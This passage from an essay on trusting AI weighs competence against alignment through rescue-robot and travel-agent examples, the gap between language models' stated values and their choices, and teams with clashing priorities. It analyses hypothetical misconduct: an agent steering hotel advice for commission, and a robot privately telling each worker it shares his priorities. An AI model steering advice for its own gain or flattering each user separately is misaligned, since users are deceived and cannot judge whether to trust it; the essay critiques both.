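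The aligned but incompetent AI and the competent but misaligned one make suitable choices equally often, so a user who counted only good and bad choices would trust them equally, even though they need different remedies. Better sensors or more training would help the first a great deal, but raising the second's competence from 95 to 100 per cent would increase its share of suitable choices only from 59 to 60 per cent. If an AI's priorities conflict with the user's more often than they agree, making it more competent makes its choices worse for the user.

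The model treats all of the AI's choices as equally important, which makes the misaligned AI look better than it should. A travel agent that earns commission may give excellent advice about trains and visas, where it gains nothing by steering the customer, but bad advice about hotels, where the most money is at stake. The customer would learn little about its choice of hotel from a long record of good train connections.

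An aligned but incompetent AI can be just as dangerous. The earlier robot with the faulty sensor shared the rescue worker's priorities, but he would still be wrong to walk through the door on its advice.

How much each of Manzini and colleagues' two conditions matters depends on the task. Almost everyone wants a gas reading to be correct, so *s* is close to 1 and the worker mainly needs to know whether the sensor works. Alignment matters more as the AI gets more discretion, such as when it decides which building to search first or how to word an apology. Hegemann and colleagues point out that people can trust an AI and work well with it on a task while it pursues outcomes they wouldn't endorse.

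The worker also needs evidence that the robot is competent and aligned, because it could be both without his having any way to know. He can learn about its competence from its record, but what it says about its priorities is weaker evidence of its alignment.

A language model's stated values may reveal little about which values it prioritises, because a model can argue convincingly for benevolence or achievement on request. Park and colleagues had one model, GPT-5.5, argue for both decisions in every dilemma from each of the two competing values. People who checked the replies usually recognised the intended value, even when the reply used it to defend the less obvious decision. The paper reports 94 per cent recognition overall, which is inconsistent with the 92 and 88 per cent it reports for the two kinds of reply that make up the total.

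*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) found a mismatch between models' stated values and their choices, which is a further reason for caution. Its method, ValueActionLens, has a model select from actions that reflect different values, according to Hegemann and colleagues. Selecting an action differs from carrying it out, so a model that passed this test could still behave differently once it controlled a calendar or a bank account.

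This gap adds to the problem of unfaithful explanations. In both cases, users can learn more from what the AI does when two priorities conflict than from what it says about either priority. They can learn the most when pleasing them and serving their values require different actions.

### A user whose priorities suit the task badly

Even a competent AI that shares a person's priorities exactly can give advice that others have good reason to reject. Suppose a rescue worker considers a burn no worse than losing ten minutes. Protective gear takes five minutes to put on, so he wants to wear it only if the chance of fire is above one in two. His robot has learned his priorities and advises him to go in without gear when the chance of fire is one in five.

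The advice is right by his own priorities. Going in without gear has an expected loss of two minutes, compared with five if he wears it. But if he is burned, his crew will spend 100 minutes getting him to safety, so the expected loss to the crew is 20 minutes. The robot's advice therefore loses the crew an average of 15 minutes per door compared with wearing the gear. There is no fire four times out of five, so his trust in the robot will probably grow.

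If the worker hasn't thought about the crew, the robot should tell him how an injury would affect them. He may then decide that the gear is worth it, because his stated priority was a poor summary of what he cares about. Telling him leaves the decision to him and tests whether the robot had learned his real priorities or only his habits.

If he knows about the harm to the crew and doesn't care, his trust in the robot may be justified in a narrow sense, because it serves his priorities. The crew has no reason to share that trust. Whether alignment justifies trust therefore depends on who is trusting the AI and what they are trusting it to do. An AI that copies its user's priorities may not deserve the trust of other people who bear much of the risk.

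An AI has less reason to depart from a user's priorities when nobody else is affected. Adults take risks that others think foolish, and an AI that quietly replaced their priorities with safer ones would be deceiving them. But people's priorities at one moment can conflict with what they want in the long run. Someone who has just argued with a sister may want to hear that the sister was wrong, but also want to be on speaking terms with her by Christmas. An AI that learns only from immediate approval will serve the first wish at the expense of the second.

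People don't always want an AI to copy them. The aggressive drivers described earlier trusted careful automated cars more than aggressive ones. A person may reasonably want an AI to make up for a weakness instead of sharing it.

### A team whose members disagree

Experiments on matching values usually pair one person with one AI, so they offer little evidence about teams whose members want different things. Part of the difficulty is that one decision may not suit every member. Suppose three workers must enter a building together, and either all of them put on protective gear, which takes five minutes, or none does. They consider a burn as bad as losing 20, 60 and 200 minutes, so they want the gear when the chance of fire is above 25, 8.3 and 2.5 per cent respectively.

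At a door where the chance is 6.7 per cent, only the most cautious of the three workers wants the gear. If the robot averages their priorities, it will treat a burn as equal to 93 minutes and recommend the gear whenever the chance is above 5.4 per cent, so it will recommend the gear here against the wishes of the other two. If it uses the middle worker's priority instead, it will recommend going in without the gear.

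If the robot averages the workers' priorities, the most cautious worker has the most influence and can gain more by exaggerating. If he claims that a burn is as bad as losing 500 minutes, the robot will recommend the gear at any door where the chance of fire is above 2.6 per cent. Exaggerating wouldn't help him if the robot used the middle priority, but the robot would then also ignore a good reason for his caution, such as a lung condition that makes any fire far more dangerous for him.

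A robot could avoid the choice by telling each worker privately that it shares his priorities. All three might then rate it highly for trust, and a researcher who averaged those ratings would conclude that the team trusted it. This would be sycophancy towards a group, and it would work only until the workers told each other what the robot had said or had to agree on a plan.

The workers could instead trust the robot because it openly follows a rule they all accept, even if they dislike some of the results. This is close to what Mayer and colleagues mean by integrity. A worker who would have chosen differently at this door can still predict what the robot will recommend and check that it applies the same rule to everyone.

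The employer or the company that built the robot will often choose that rule. In their review, Mehrotra and colleagues describe trustworthiness as a contested concept "shaped by those with the power to define it", and a rescue crew may have little of that power. If the rule puts speed first at every door, the cautious worker will be overruled every time. He would then have good reason to trust the robot to follow the rule, but none to trust it with his safety unless the crew also lets him stop and put on his own gear.
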